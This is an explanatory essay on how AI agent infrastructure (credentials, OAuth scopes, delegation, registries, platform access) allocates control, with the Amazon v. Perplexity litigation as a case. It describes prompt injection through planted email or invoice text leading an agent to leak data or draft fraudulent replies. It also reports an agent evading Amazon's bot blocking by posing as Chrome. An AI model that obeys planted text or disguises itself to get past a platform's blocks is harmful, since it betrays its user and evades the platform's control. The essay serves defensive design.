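# How the Design of AI Agent Infrastructure Allocates Authority, and Why It Becomes Hard to Change

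## What is agent infrastructure, and how can a design hold authority?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions in other software. A chatbot can tell someone which pump fits a broken dishwasher, and an agent can also order it from a shop's website. To place the order, the agent needs several things outside the AI model: a way to send requests to other programs, proof that it may use an account, a shop whose software accepts the order, and a means of payment. These make up agent infrastructure, and the people who design it decide much about who controls what the agent does, often without meaning to.

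### How an agent acts

Suppose a user asks an agent to find and buy that pump. The user is the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The language model inside the agent only produces text, so it cannot open a web page or move money. The agent's developer therefore gives the model a list of tools, which are operations in other software, such as a search of a shop's catalogue. To use one, the model produces a tool call, a structured request to fetch data or perform an action. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, written for developers who build on the company's Claude models, sets out a format in which a call contains an identifier, the name of the tool and the inputs. For the pump, the main input might be the dishwasher's model number.

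Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model proposes a call, such as a search, and either the developer's code or Anthropic's servers run it and pass the result back. The model then reads the result and proposes the next step. Whoever writes the code that handles the call can inspect it, hold it until the user clicks "approve", or drop it.

Where that code runs affects what the developer can control. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* separates client tools, which run in the developer's application, from server tools such as web search, which run on Anthropic's machines. The user probably notices no difference, but with a client tool the developer can stop a particular search before it happens. With the server version, the developer can choose whether to enable search, but the results arrive in the same response as the model's answer, after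 the search has run.

Next the request reaches the shop, which is a platform, meaning a website, app or operating system on which an agent acts and whose operator can set terms of entry. The agent presents a credential, a piece of data such as a password or digital token that shows it may use an account. Each credential has a scope, the list of actions and data it allows. A narrow scope might let the agent read past orders but not place a new one. The shop's software then returns a list of pumps, an error message, or a puzzle for keeping out bots. To exchange these messages, the programs on both sides need a shared set of rules, called a protocol. Some protocols are as old as the web, and others are specific to agents, such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI applications to tools and data.

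Two agents with the same model can give their users quite different amounts of control, because developers build the software around the model in very different ways. Hu (2026), in *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, compared 70 publicly available agent projects by reading their source code and technical documents. Some give the agent broad power to run commands with minimal controls, while others confine it to an isolated environment, ask for approval and keep records for audit. Moderate isolation was common, high-assurance auditing was rare, and more capable projects did not reliably have more mature controls. Hu found the projects by keyword search and by following references from one to the next, so the study is better evidence of the range of designs than of how common each is among the agents people use.

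### Attribution, interaction and response

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) define agent infrastructure as technical systems and shared protocols, external to agents, that mediate and influence how agents interact with their surroundings. They compare work on a model's own behaviour to driver training, and agent infrastructure to traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras. Their definition excludes what an agent needs just to run, such as memory and cloud computing. It also excludes laws, although they expect infrastructure to help apply them.

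They give infrastructure three functions. Attribution ties actions and other information to a particular agent, user or other party. One form is identity binding, which means checking someone's identity and linking it to the agent or its actions. The link need not be public. An intermediary could hold the dishwasher owner's name and release it only if something went wrong. Until then, the shop would know only that a real person was behind the order.

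Interaction covers how infrastructure shapes an agent's dealings with others. A shop might open an agent channel, a separate entrance for agent traffic, and close it during an attack while human customers keep shopping. An oversight layer combines monitoring, which detects when somebody should step in, with an interface for doing so. For example, a user's oversight layer could hold any order above $50.

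Response means detecting harmful actions and correcting them. It includes channels for reporting incidents, and rollbacks, which void or undo what an agent has done. If an agent orders a pump that does not fit, a rollback cancels the order and refunds the buyer.

Chan and colleagues write mainly for people who might build these systems, but they leave open some questions about authority, such as who may read the information an oversight layer generates and who may ask the intermediary for the user's name. They also note that the builders have their own interests. An AI company could hesitate to let users restrict activities that earn it money, such as making purchases or viewing advertisements. Merchants may resist rollbacks because demand is harder to predict when customers can reverse orders.

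Their catalogue gives less attention to other things that affect the purchase just as much, including the shop's interface and the product data the shop releases. Defaults, the settings that apply when nobody makes a choice, may determine whether the user gets an approval screen. Payment companies' rules and fees can make one way of buying cheaper than another. All of these belong to agent infrastructure in the wider sense of the term, which is the sense needed to answer questions about authority.

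### Five powers over one purchase

Authority over an agent means effective power over its actions, whether or not the law grants it. It consists of five powers: to permit an action, to block it, to see what the agent read or did, to undo an action afterwards, and to set the rules in advance for which requests are possible and what counts as a valid one.

Keeping these apart is useful because different parties often hold them. The user may permit the purchase, but the shop may still block it. The payment company may reverse the charge without knowing which pump the shop sent. The table shows the order under one plausible arrangement, in which the developer runs the tools, the shop accepts agents that use a customer's account, and the user pays by card.

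| Step | User | Agent developer | Protocol author | Platform (the shop) | Payment company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for the pump and connects a shop account and a card | Permits; can withdraw access later | Sees the request; sets the rules on what the agent offers to do | – | Sets the rules on what access a customer can hand over | Sets the rules on storing the card |
| The model proposes a search and software runs it | Blocks, if the developer built an approval step | Permits, sees, blocks | Sets the rules on what a call contains | – | – |
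| The shop answers | Sees what the agent reports | Sees the shop's reply | Sets the rules on the form of the reply | Permits, sees, blocks; sets the terms of entry | – |
| The agent orders and pays | Permits, for this order or in advance | Sees the order; can block it before it leaves | Sets the rules on what proof of consent goes with it | Permits, sees, blocks | Permits, sees the amount, blocks |
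| The pump does not fit | Asks for a refund | Can offer a cancel button, but cannot force a refund | Sets the rules on whether a standard cancellation message exists | Undoes, by accepting a cancellation or return | Undoes, by reversing the charge |

The protocol author never sees an order and cannot stop one, but its one power, deciding what the payment message can contain, affects every purchase that agents make through the protocol. If the message has no field for a spending limit, the user can still set a limit with the developer, but the shop will have no standard way to find out about it. Mistakes in the protocol may also last, since Chan and colleagues warn that widely adopted infrastructure could be difficult to reverse.

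The user permits a great deal but sees little. Some of the user's powers, such as the approval step in the second row, exist only because another party built them. Others may come from law. Chan and colleagues point out that US federal legislation lets consumers dispute fraudulent card charges, so cardholders may be able to reverse a charge even if the merchant offers no way to do so. It is much less clear that this protection would help someone whose agent simply chose the wrong pump.

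The purchase needs approval from the user, the developer, the shop and the payment company, so any one of them can stop it. In *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web*, Chaffer distinguishes delegation from a platform's permission. Delegation gives an agent limited power to act for a principal and records that the two are distinct. In Chaffer's account, it should govern on whose behalf the agent acts, while the platform's permission governs where it may act. Anyone who controls the interfaces in between has what Chaffer calls "bottleneck power", because a shop can refuse an agent access even when its user has fully authorised it.

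### Design as a form of regulation

The idea that designers govern other people's conduct is much older than AI agents. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued for it in a famous 1980 essay, "Do Artifacts Have Politics?". His best-known example was some two hundred low overpasses on Long Island's parkways, which the New York official Robert Moses built from the 1920s on. In Winner's account, Moses specified low bridges to keep buses off the parkways, along with the poor and black New Yorkers who depended on buses to reach the beaches. On this view, Moses built a social policy into the bridges, where it could outlast him. Winner also allowed that an earlier arrangement can favour some interests over others without anyone intending it.

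The legal scholar Joel Reidenberg (1997) applied a similar idea to computer networks. *Lex Informatica* argues that technical capabilities and system design choices impose rules on everyone who takes part, in addition to the rules set by law and government regulation. Reidenberg called these technical rules "lex informatica." Even a user's own settings create local default rules. Kaminski (2023) points out that the rules are made by actors outside the legal system, working in institutions outside it. Reidenberg wanted policymakers to understand and encourage these technical rules, and did not conclude that networks would escape law.

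Lawrence Lessig popularised the argument, and Grimmelmann (2005) names Reidenberg's article as its most important intellectual precursor. In *Cyberspace's Constitution* (2000), Lessig set architecture beside laws, social norms and markets as a regulator of behaviour. Cohen (2023) calls this scheme simple and flat, which seems fair, but Lessig's examples are more careful. *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* (Lessig, 2000) starts from TCP/IP, the basic protocols of the internet, which move data between networks without identifying the contents or the real sender. This design makes it hard for a government that wants to control speech to find the speaker, whatever the local law on free speech.

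In a second example, a driver who shows her licence to prove her age also reveals her name and address. A digital certificate could prove that she is an adult and reveal nothing else, but a design that disclosed everything on the certificate each time would work equally well. Lessig argued that programmers choose between the two designs, and that they will choose privacy only if the market or the law gives them a reason to. The designer of a shopping agent's credential faces much the same choice. The shop needs to know that somebody will pay and can answer for the order, and the design determines whether the shop also learns the buyer's name.

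Lessig thought that code influenced outcomes without fully determining them. The architecture of the early internet made speech hard to control but not impossible, and businesses were already adding ways to identify people on top of it.

### Can a design fix the outcome?

Winner's bridges are a poor example of what he used them to show. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced the story to two conversations reported in Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, one with an engineer who had worked for Moses and one with a regional planner who remembered measuring a bridge at eleven feet. Joerges could find no earlier source for the motive attributed to Moses.

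The bridges did not cut off access to the beaches either. A railway had served Long Island since 1877, ordinary roads ran alongside and across the parkways, and Moses built an expressway next to them. The strongest evidence against Winner is that parkways across the United States excluded buses and trucks anyway, so higher bridges on Long Island would not have let buses through. Joerges mentions one exception, near Washington. Jones Beach, the best known of the beaches, did remain white, but for other reasons. Moses wrote in 1951 that the 80-cent one-way fare was driving low-income families to Coney Island.

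Joerges concluded from this that the power of a built thing lies in its authorisation, meaning the accepted rules about who may use it, and hardly ever in its physical form. On Long Island, a legal ban, rather than the low bridges, kept buses off the road. Joerges still suggested a middle position between the view that designs hold power in their physical form and the view that they have no effect and everything is interpretation. In a reply to critics, *Scams Cannot Be Busted* (1999), Joerges denied having set out to disprove Winner's account.

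The objection defeats the strong claim that a designer can build in a social result and rely on it to appear. It has less force against the claim that a design can contain rules, especially when the design is software. On the parkway, the ban was separate from the bridge, but at an online shop the rule and the barrier are often the same code, since a list of approved agents both sets who may enter and keeps the others out.

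A weaker claim still holds, which is that design changes who must make an effort to get their way. Even the bridges fit this claim, because if New York had lifted the ban on buses, someone would still have had to pay to raise the overpasses, and engineers told Joerges that this would have been very expensive. Grimmelmann makes the same point about code and law in *Regulation by Software*. People can often ignore a legal default rule, because it operates only when one party invokes the legal system, but they cannot ignore a decision made by software and can at best take steps to undo it.

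Two shops might both forbid purchases by AI agents. The first states the ban only in its terms of use, so an agent's order for a pump ships unless someone at the shop notices the agent and objects. The second shop's software rejects the order, which shifts the burden to the user, who then has to argue with customer service, find another seller, or buy the pump without the agent.

The real dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity involves both kinds of effort. As Chaffer recounts, Amazon went to court in November 2025 over Comet, a Perplexity browser whose agent shops on users' behalf. Amazon alleges that the agent got around its bot-blocking systems and presented itself as the ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity answered that Comet acted as the user's authorised representative. If Amazon's account is right, its barriers, like the Long Island bridges, made access harder without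 preventing it. Perplexity had to work to get in, and Amazon then had to turn to a court to get it out. Companies of that size have the resources to do this. Someone who wants a $30 pump may decide it isn't worth an afternoon on the phone, so the shop's refusal will usually stand.

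## Who decides which actions an agent may take?

When an agent places an order with a shop, the shop's software has to check who is asking (authentication) and decide what that party may do (authorisation). *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines the two terms in much the same way. A bank clerk who checks a customer's passport has authenticated the customer but has not yet authorised access to the vault.

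Agents complicate identity checks because a service has two parties to identify. South (2025) edited *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a whitepaper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity. The whitepaper explains that a service has to confirm that the agent is genuine software from a known source. The service also has to confirm who the user is and record what the user meant to authorize. Both checks matter because an impostor can use a genuine agent, and the agent acting for a genuine user can be fake.

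### Passwords, keys and tokens

The simplest way to let an agent into an account is to give it the password. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that this has quickly become common. The agent's login looks the same to the service as any other, so the service cannot apply different rules to the agent. The agent gets access to everything the password opens, and the user can revoke that access only by changing the password, which also locks out every other program that uses it.

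Many developers instead use an API key, a long string of characters that a program sends with each request. The owner can withdraw access by having the service cancel that key, without changing the password. But anyone with a copy of the key can use it. According to NIST's post, keys give broad access, and people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs, where the owner may never learn that somebody has copied one.

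OAuth, the standard that MCP uses for authorisation, lets a user give an agent access without sharing their password with it. The agent's software sends the user to an authorisation server, which the mail provider or the user's employer might run. The user logs in there and sees a list of the permissions the agent would get. If the user agrees, the server issues a token, which the agent presents with each request.

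A well-designed token has limits that a password lacks. Its scope can restrict the agent to a few actions, and its expiry time ends the agent's access even if nobody remembers to revoke it. It can also name an intended recipient, so that a bank would reject a token meant for the mail server. The authorisation server can revoke the token early without changing the password or interrupting other programs' access. Some tokens work only together with a secret cryptographic key that the agent holds, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it.

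With OAuth, the user gains the power to revoke a single agent's access. The service gains more power, because it defines the permissions, called scopes, that the user can grant. The agent's developer decides which scopes to request, and the user may have to accept them all or go without the agent. In a company, the employer may take over the user's choice entirely. South recommends that organisations move these decisions to a central identity provider, the service that manages staff logins, where administrators can set one policy for everybody. Employees then see fewer approval requests but have less say over what agents may do.

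A revoked token can keep working until it expires if the service checking it doesn't ask the server that issued it. Short lifetimes help, but an agent whose task runs for days then needs a way to renew its token, which brings back some of the risk. South suggests limiting the number of operations instead of the time, since a fast agent can make hundreds of requests in a few seconds. A token that allows only twenty operations limits the damage even if nobody revokes it in time.

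### Acting as the user, or for the user

A token may still identify only the user. The agent is then impersonating the user, and the shop's records will look as if the user placed the order in person. Under delegation, the token identifies both the user and the agent. South explains that in a common format, the "sub" field identifies the user who gave the authority and the "act" field identifies the agent using it.

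A procedure called OAuth token exchange can produce such a token. The agent submits a token it already holds and asks the authorisation server for a new one, perhaps for a different service or with fewer permissions. If the server's policy allows the exchange, the new token identifies both the user and the agent. Nobody has to share a password. Whoever writes the server's policy decides which delegations can happen.

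Delegation helps the user in a dispute, because the log shows that the agent placed the order for the wrong pump. It also helps the shop, which can block the agent while the user keeps shopping by hand. The shop can't do this if the agent impersonates the user, and some agents do so because of how they work. For example, an agent that clicks through a website in the user's browser bypasses the controls in services' programming interfaces. South considers it nearly impossible to tell such an agent's actions from the user's.

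### How much power should an agent have?

Saltzer and Schroeder also proposed principles for designing secure systems, which the lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* paraphrase. Under least privilege, a program has only the powers it needs to do its job. Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses anything not specifically allowed.

Suppose a user bans a mail agent from deleting or forwarding messages and allows everything else. If the mail provider later adds a way to schedule messages, the agent can use it immediately because the ban doesn't cover it. If the user had instead listed the permitted actions, the agent couldn't schedule messages until someone added scheduling to the list. Fail-safe defaults, such as a list of permitted actions, therefore require whoever wants the agent to have more power to get the list changed.

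Least privilege is harder to apply to agents. Payroll software needs the same few records every month, but an agent told to "sort out the problem with the supplier" may need emails, a contract, a calendar, or something nobody expected. In a NIST concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". If the user grants too little access, the agent keeps stopping to ask for more, and people who face many such requests tend to approve them without checking. If the user grants enough access for every possibility, the agent holds permissions it will rarely need.

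One proposal is to let the user approve an aim, such as booking travel for a conference, and have software translate it into specific permissions. South expects this to keep the agent within firm limits even if it misunderstands the request. But this works only if the translation is right, and because the user approves only the aim, the company that wrote the software makes much of the decision about what the agent may do.

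### The confused deputy

A program can also misuse a power that it has good reason to hold. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could tell the compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, where to write its debugging notes. The compiler also collected statistics in its own directory, so the staff had given it permission to write files there. That directory also contained the company's billing records. A user who had no permission to change the billing file gave its name as the place for the notes, and the compiler used its own permission to write over the file.

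Hardy traced the accident to "authority stemming from two sources". The compiler wrote debugging notes on the user's behalf and statistics on the company's, but it had no way to indicate which authority it was using. Checking for the billing file's name would have missed other sensitive files, and banning writes to the whole directory would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

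Hardy's answer was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that both identifies a file and authorises its use. The user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of typing the file's name. A user without a ticket for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it.

South gives a modern case in which a chief financial officer's agent answers questions in a team chat. The agent can read salary data because the officer can, so it may well answer when a colleague asks about salaries. Nobody has stolen a credential, and every access check has worked as intended. The agent should use only the permissions that everyone in the chat shares, but South reports that the agent has no standard method for doing so.

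Agents are also worse deputies than the compiler, which could at least tell a file name from a command. A language model receives its user's instructions and a stranger's email as text in the same input. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which means planting text that the model treats as an instruction. Capabilities solve only part of the problem. The stranger cannot give the agent a ticket for sending mail, but the agent may already hold the user's ticket, and the planted text may lead the agent to use it. It is safest not to give the agent that ticket at all.

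### Limits outside the model

Developers can try to prevent this with an instruction, such as "never send an email without asking". The model will probably comply, but its output also depends on the rest of its input, including the planted text. An instruction therefore leaves the final decision with the model and gives some influence to anyone who can add text to its input. If the agent's access token does not permit sending email, however, the mail server rejects the request regardless of why the model made it. With a limit outside the model like this, the decision belongs to whoever sets the policy and runs the software that enforces it.

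NIST's post says that "model-only" guardrails cannot yet fully handle the security problems that agents bring. It also warns that an agent with strictly limited permissions may still gain more by exploiting a software flaw or finding a forgotten credential. Limits set outside the model are also too blunt for some rules. A mail server can block an agent from sending email, but it has no permission setting for "do not promise the supplier a discount", so developers still need to give the model instructions for matters of judgment.

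### One mailbox and three agents

Suppose Maria, who runs a café, wants an agent to handle emails from suppliers. She could give it full access to her mailbox, or she could let it read one folder, open the attachments there and draft replies for her to send. The table shows both options. It also shows what happens under the narrower option if her agent passes part of the work to an invoice agent, which then asks a translation agent to read an Italian invoice.

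| Action | Maria's agent, full access | Maria's agent, narrow grant | Invoice agent | Translation agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open attachments in the suppliers folder | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read messages in the suppliers folder | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Draft replies | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Read other folders | Yes | No | No | No |
| Send messages | Yes | No | No | No |
| Delete messages | Yes | No | No | No |
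| Set up automatic forwarding | Yes | No | No | No |

An agent with full access to Maria's mailbox may also be able to get into accounts she never connected to it, because many websites reset a forgotten password by emailing a link. If an attacker sends her an email with instructions to forward her bank statements to a stranger, the agent can find them, send them and delete the evidence. With the narrow grant, the worst the agent can do in the mailbox in response to the same email is write a bad draft, which does harm only if Maria sends it without reading it properly.

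Maria can choose the narrow grant only if her mail provider offers it. If the provider's smallest scope is "read all mail", the agent's developer could add a gateway that holds this broad permission and lets through only requests about the one folder. South describes gateways that do a similar job for older systems. The agent then cannot reach the rest of her mail, but the gateway's operator can, so Maria has to trust that operator instead.

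Each agent in the chain may pass on only permissions that it has itself, a rule that security engineers call scope attenuation. Once one agent withholds a permission, no later agent can get it back. Maria's agent withholds permission to draft replies, and the invoice agent withholds permission to read messages, so the translation agent can only open attachments in the suppliers folder.

The rule limits what each agent can do directly, but the confused deputy problem can still occur. A forged invoice might contain planted text about a change of bank account. The translation agent cannot write drafts, but it sends its translation to the invoice agent, which reports to Maria's agent, and that agent can write drafts. Maria might then find a draft in her mailbox confirming the new account details.

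Who controls a chain of delegation depends on the type of token. With token exchange, an agent must return to the authorisation server whenever it wants a narrower token for the next agent. This takes time, but the server's operator can refuse any delegation and revoke access more easily. Other token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let an agent restrict its token and delegate to another agent without contacting the issuer, so the issuer may not know who ends up holding the token.

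South sees no clear, immediate way to pass a revocation down a chain of such tokens, and calls the problem largely unsolved. Services can alert each other through a protocol called the Shared Signals Framework, but an alert reaches only the services that take part. So if Maria withdraws her own agent's access, an agent further down the chain that she has never heard of may keep its access.

### Identity between organisations

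South judged in October 2025 that existing standards work well inside a single trust domain, where one authority vouches for everyone (such as a company's own systems), but have serious gaps between organisations. A financial advice agent, for example, might need data from a user's bank, an investment platform and a credit agency. No single identity provider covers all three, so the investment platform has to decide whether to accept the bank's evidence that the user authorised the agent. Draft standards would let the agent swap one organisation's token for another's while preserving the record of who authorised whom. The second organisation must still trust the first, and an agent whose identity comes from an unfamiliar issuer may be refused access.

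MCP went to the other extreme with dynamic client registration, which lets any program register with a server and receive credentials. South objects that this creates many anonymous clients with no accountable developer. Companies such as Microsoft and Okta have been building their own identity systems for agents, which work together only to a limited extent. South fears that an agent will come to need dozens of identities to do its job.

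Booth and colleagues proposed in February 2026 that NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) show how existing standards, including OAuth, could work for agents. They asked for comments on questions such as whether an agent's identity should be fixed or change with its task, and how an agent can prove its authority to take a particular action. The first effort would cover agents inside enterprises but not external agents from untrusted sources. That scope makes sense for a laboratory that wants to build a working example, but it excludes cases such as a shop receiving an order from a stranger's agent.

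Galluzzo (2026), who co-wrote the concept paper, says in the conference session *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that it drew more than 600 formal responses. In its August post, which draws on the comments, NIST accepts that consumer agents are harder to deal with because businesses have little or no control over these agents' identity. NIST predicts that people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure way is also the easy way. The NCCoE has since published a summary of the comments and takes further feedback on a rolling basis, but its web page for the project, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), still describes the project as potential.

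### Who keeps the register?

Organisations that do not know each other's agents can use a registry, a third party that records who is behind each agent. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design from a workshop they held that August. A person or company registers an agent and receives a pseudonymous identifier for it, which works like a licence plate. The registry can trace the identifier to its owner if something goes wrong. A shop may skip the check, confirm only that the identifier exists, or ask for details from the agent's profile, such as what the agent has permission to do. A neutral party could hold the sensitive data and release it only through due process of law.

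Supporters of a registry argue that it would help hold someone accountable for an agent's actions. In July 2026, agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and it took some time to trace them back to the company. Hadfield and colleagues worry that victims would have no recourse against an attacker who was harder to trace. OAuth does not solve this problem because, as Chan and colleagues explain, an OAuth token belongs to one service, so it cannot link an agent's activity at different services or connect sub-agents to the agent that created them.

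In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that current protocols can show that an agent had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose an independent legal registry and say organisations should admit only registered agents.

A rule like that would let the registry's operator decide what proof of identity to accept, which agents to admit and when to remove one. If every shop and bank insisted on registration, an agent that lost its entry could do very little anywhere, even if its user, its developer and the shop were all happy for it to act. Identity providers already have a small version of this power inside companies. South wants the deletion of an agent's identity to remove its access in every connected system at once, which is what a company needs when someone has hijacked an agent. But a mistaken deletion would also cut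 off a legitimate agent from all those systems at once.

The same rule creates both accountability and exclusion. Criminals can decline to register, so a registry does little to stop them unless businesses turn unregistered agents away. Those businesses will then also turn away hobbyists who run agents at home and small developers who cannot manage the paperwork. South foresees a "two-tiered web", in which identified agents get in and anonymous ones face restrictions.

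Privacy is at risk too. If shops check agents by querying the registry, its operator may learn which agents deal with which businesses. South notes that the traceability that auditors need also makes it possible to follow people's agents from site to site and build detailed profiles. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could endanger people and discourage whistleblowers, and that attackers could use agents' IDs to pick out valuable targets. Cryptography can reduce the problem by letting an agent prove, without revealing its identity, that it is allowed to read certain medical records, for example. South thinks fitting these methods into existing identity standards and regulations remains difficult.

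Hadfield and colleagues would make checks stricter when the stakes are higher, just as people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. That seems right, since an agent that orders biological materials could do far more harm than one that orders a dishwasher pump. But this doesn't settle who should run the registry. A single operator would have great power over agents, while competing operators might win customers by checking less. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. They cite evidence from Edelman (2009) that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without one.

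## Can a website or app refuse an agent that a user has authorised?

Until a registry of agents exists and businesses agree to use it, each platform decides for itself which agents to admit. How well it can enforce that decision depends largely on how the agent accesses the platform.

### Two ways in

An agent can reach a platform through a programming interface, a set of requests that the platform has agreed to accept from other software. It can also use the screen interface, the pages and buttons built for people, by reading the screen, clicking and typing. Muse, an assistant that Meta launched in September 2026, does both. It connects directly to services such as Gmail, Ticketmaster and Shopify, as Kitson (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent*. Amazon does not allow outside agents in its store, so Muse used the ordinary web pages instead.

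A programming interface leaves most of the power with the platform. A shop might let agents search its catalogue for a dishwasher pump but not order one, or give them prices without customer reviews. Because the shop issues a credential to each developer, it can tell which developer's agent is making a request. It can limit the number of requests or withdraw the credential, which cuts off everyone who uses that agent. As with any scope, the user can grant only what the shop offers. Developers get reliable data in a fixed format, but they depend on a company that may later restrict or withdraw access.

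The screen interface shifts power towards the user and the developer. The agent can do nearly anything the user can do on the site, and nobody has to ask the shop first. The developer decides how the agent chooses among the pumps on the page, regardless of the order in which the shop lists them. But the user loses the option of giving the agent limited access, because a logged-in browser session usually opens the whole account. The agent also has to handle pages that may change overnight and product descriptions that may contain planted instructions.

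To refuse agents that use its ordinary website or app, a shop must first detect them. Browsers identify themselves to every site with a short line of text called the user-agent string, and an agent could use it to identify itself too. Sites can also publish a file called robots.txt that lists the automated visitors they do not want. Amazon has used this file to exclude two of OpenAI's bots, although the file is not legally binding and a bot can ignore it, as EMARKETER notes in *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises*. Both methods depend on the cooperation of the agent's developer, and Amazon's dispute with Perplexity was about Perplexity's refusal to cooperate.

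### How Amazon came to sue

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity predates Comet, Perplexity's browser. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), traced it to November 2024, when Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" feature placed customers' orders through a handful of Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Kaba pointed out that customers might have trouble returning items ordered through another party's account. Perplexity agreed to stop this practice.

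In August 2025 Amazon noticed that the Assistant, the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser, was shopping in its store while the browser identified itself as Google Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent and blocked it when Perplexity refused. According to Kaba, Perplexity released a new version within 24 hours that got around the block. The companies still dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the browser's identification after the block.

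Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Amazon argued in its complaint that a trespass with "code rather than a lockpick" was still unlawful (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity had already called Amazon's legal threats bullying. It maintained that an agent inherits its user's permissions, whereas Amazon demanded disclosure and consent (Digital Watch, *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*).

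On March 9, 2026, the district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction ordering Perplexity to stop using Comet's agent to buy from Amazon while the case continued (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots*, 2026). Such an order requires the judge to predict who will probably win. Judge Maxine Chesney had indicated that it was a close decision, but she found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon".

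Perplexity appealed the next day, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the injunction on hold. At the hearing on June 11, one of its judges worried about "unintended consequences" of upholding the injunction under a decades-old computer fraud law, according to Law360's (2026) file on *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* On August 4, the court cancelled the injunction and sent the case back.

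### The path of the data

Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote the opinion for a panel of three judges. It turned on which computer talked to which. Suppose a Comet user asks the Assistant to find the pump on Amazon:

1. The browser, on the user's own computer, requests a page from Amazon's servers and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers.
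3. AI systems on those servers work out the next step, such as opening the second result, and send an instruction back.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, and the browser asks Amazon for the next page.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court relied on a brief for this point, filed by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and several allies including Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) adds that the user's Amazon password stays on the user's device, as does the cookie, a string of characters that Amazon sends the browser after a login to recognise the customer next time. Comet works like any other browser in this respect.

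The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. Smith read "whoever" to mean a person or a company, which excludes the Assistant, and treated it as a tool. The remaining question was whether Perplexity had used that tool to access Amazon's computers. Following an earlier Supreme Court decision, Smith took access to mean entering a computer system. On that reading, the user had entered Amazon's system with the Assistant's help, and Perplexity had not entered it by receiving screenshots and returning instructions.

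In a December 2025 filing, which MLex summarised in *Amazon files reply supporting injunction in US case against Perplexity AI* (2025), Amazon had argued that the agent existed on Perplexity's system and did the sending and receiving, even if the traffic went through the user's computer. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout. Neither description fits very well, because Perplexity's servers don't fetch the page and Safari doesn't choose what to buy. Smith accepted that existing cases offered no perfect parallel.

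The panel was also cautious because the CFAA is mainly a criminal law, and under the rule of lenity courts resolve real ambiguity in such laws in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity had violated the CFAA by accessing Amazon's computers, a customer who asked it to buy a pump might have aided a federal crime. Smith thought Congress was unlikely to have wanted that.

The court decided the appeal on access, so it did not rule on authorisation, including whether a user's permission overrides Amazon's refusal. If a later court finds that a developer did access a platform's computers, it will still have to decide whose permission counts.

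### If the browser ran on Perplexity's servers

An older Ninth Circuit case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), suggests how a court might answer this question. Power ran a website that showed people their contacts from several social networks in one place. In a promotion that rewarded users for inviting others, it caused messages to be sent to users' friends through Facebook, and it continued after Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and tried to block it. The court held Power liable under the CFAA. Users had agreed to share the promotion, but their consent did not protect Power once Facebook had withdrawn permission.

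Amazon could reasonably compare its dispute with Perplexity to Facebook's dispute with Power. In both, the platform sent a letter and put up a block, and the company continued despite them. Smith distinguished the cases mainly on whether the company had accessed the platform's computers. The 2016 court had assumed without discussion that Power accessed Facebook's computers, and its description implied that Power had reached Facebook's servers. Perplexity disputed that it had accessed Amazon's computers, and won on that point.

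Suppose Perplexity moved the browser to its own servers. The user would still type "find me this pump" and see the same order confirmation, but a Perplexity computer would log in with the user's credentials, request Amazon's pages and submit the order. Perplexity could no longer argue that only the customer's machine had contacted Amazon, and the facts would look much more like Power's. Smith expressly left open whether, on different facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant in a way that amounts to entry.

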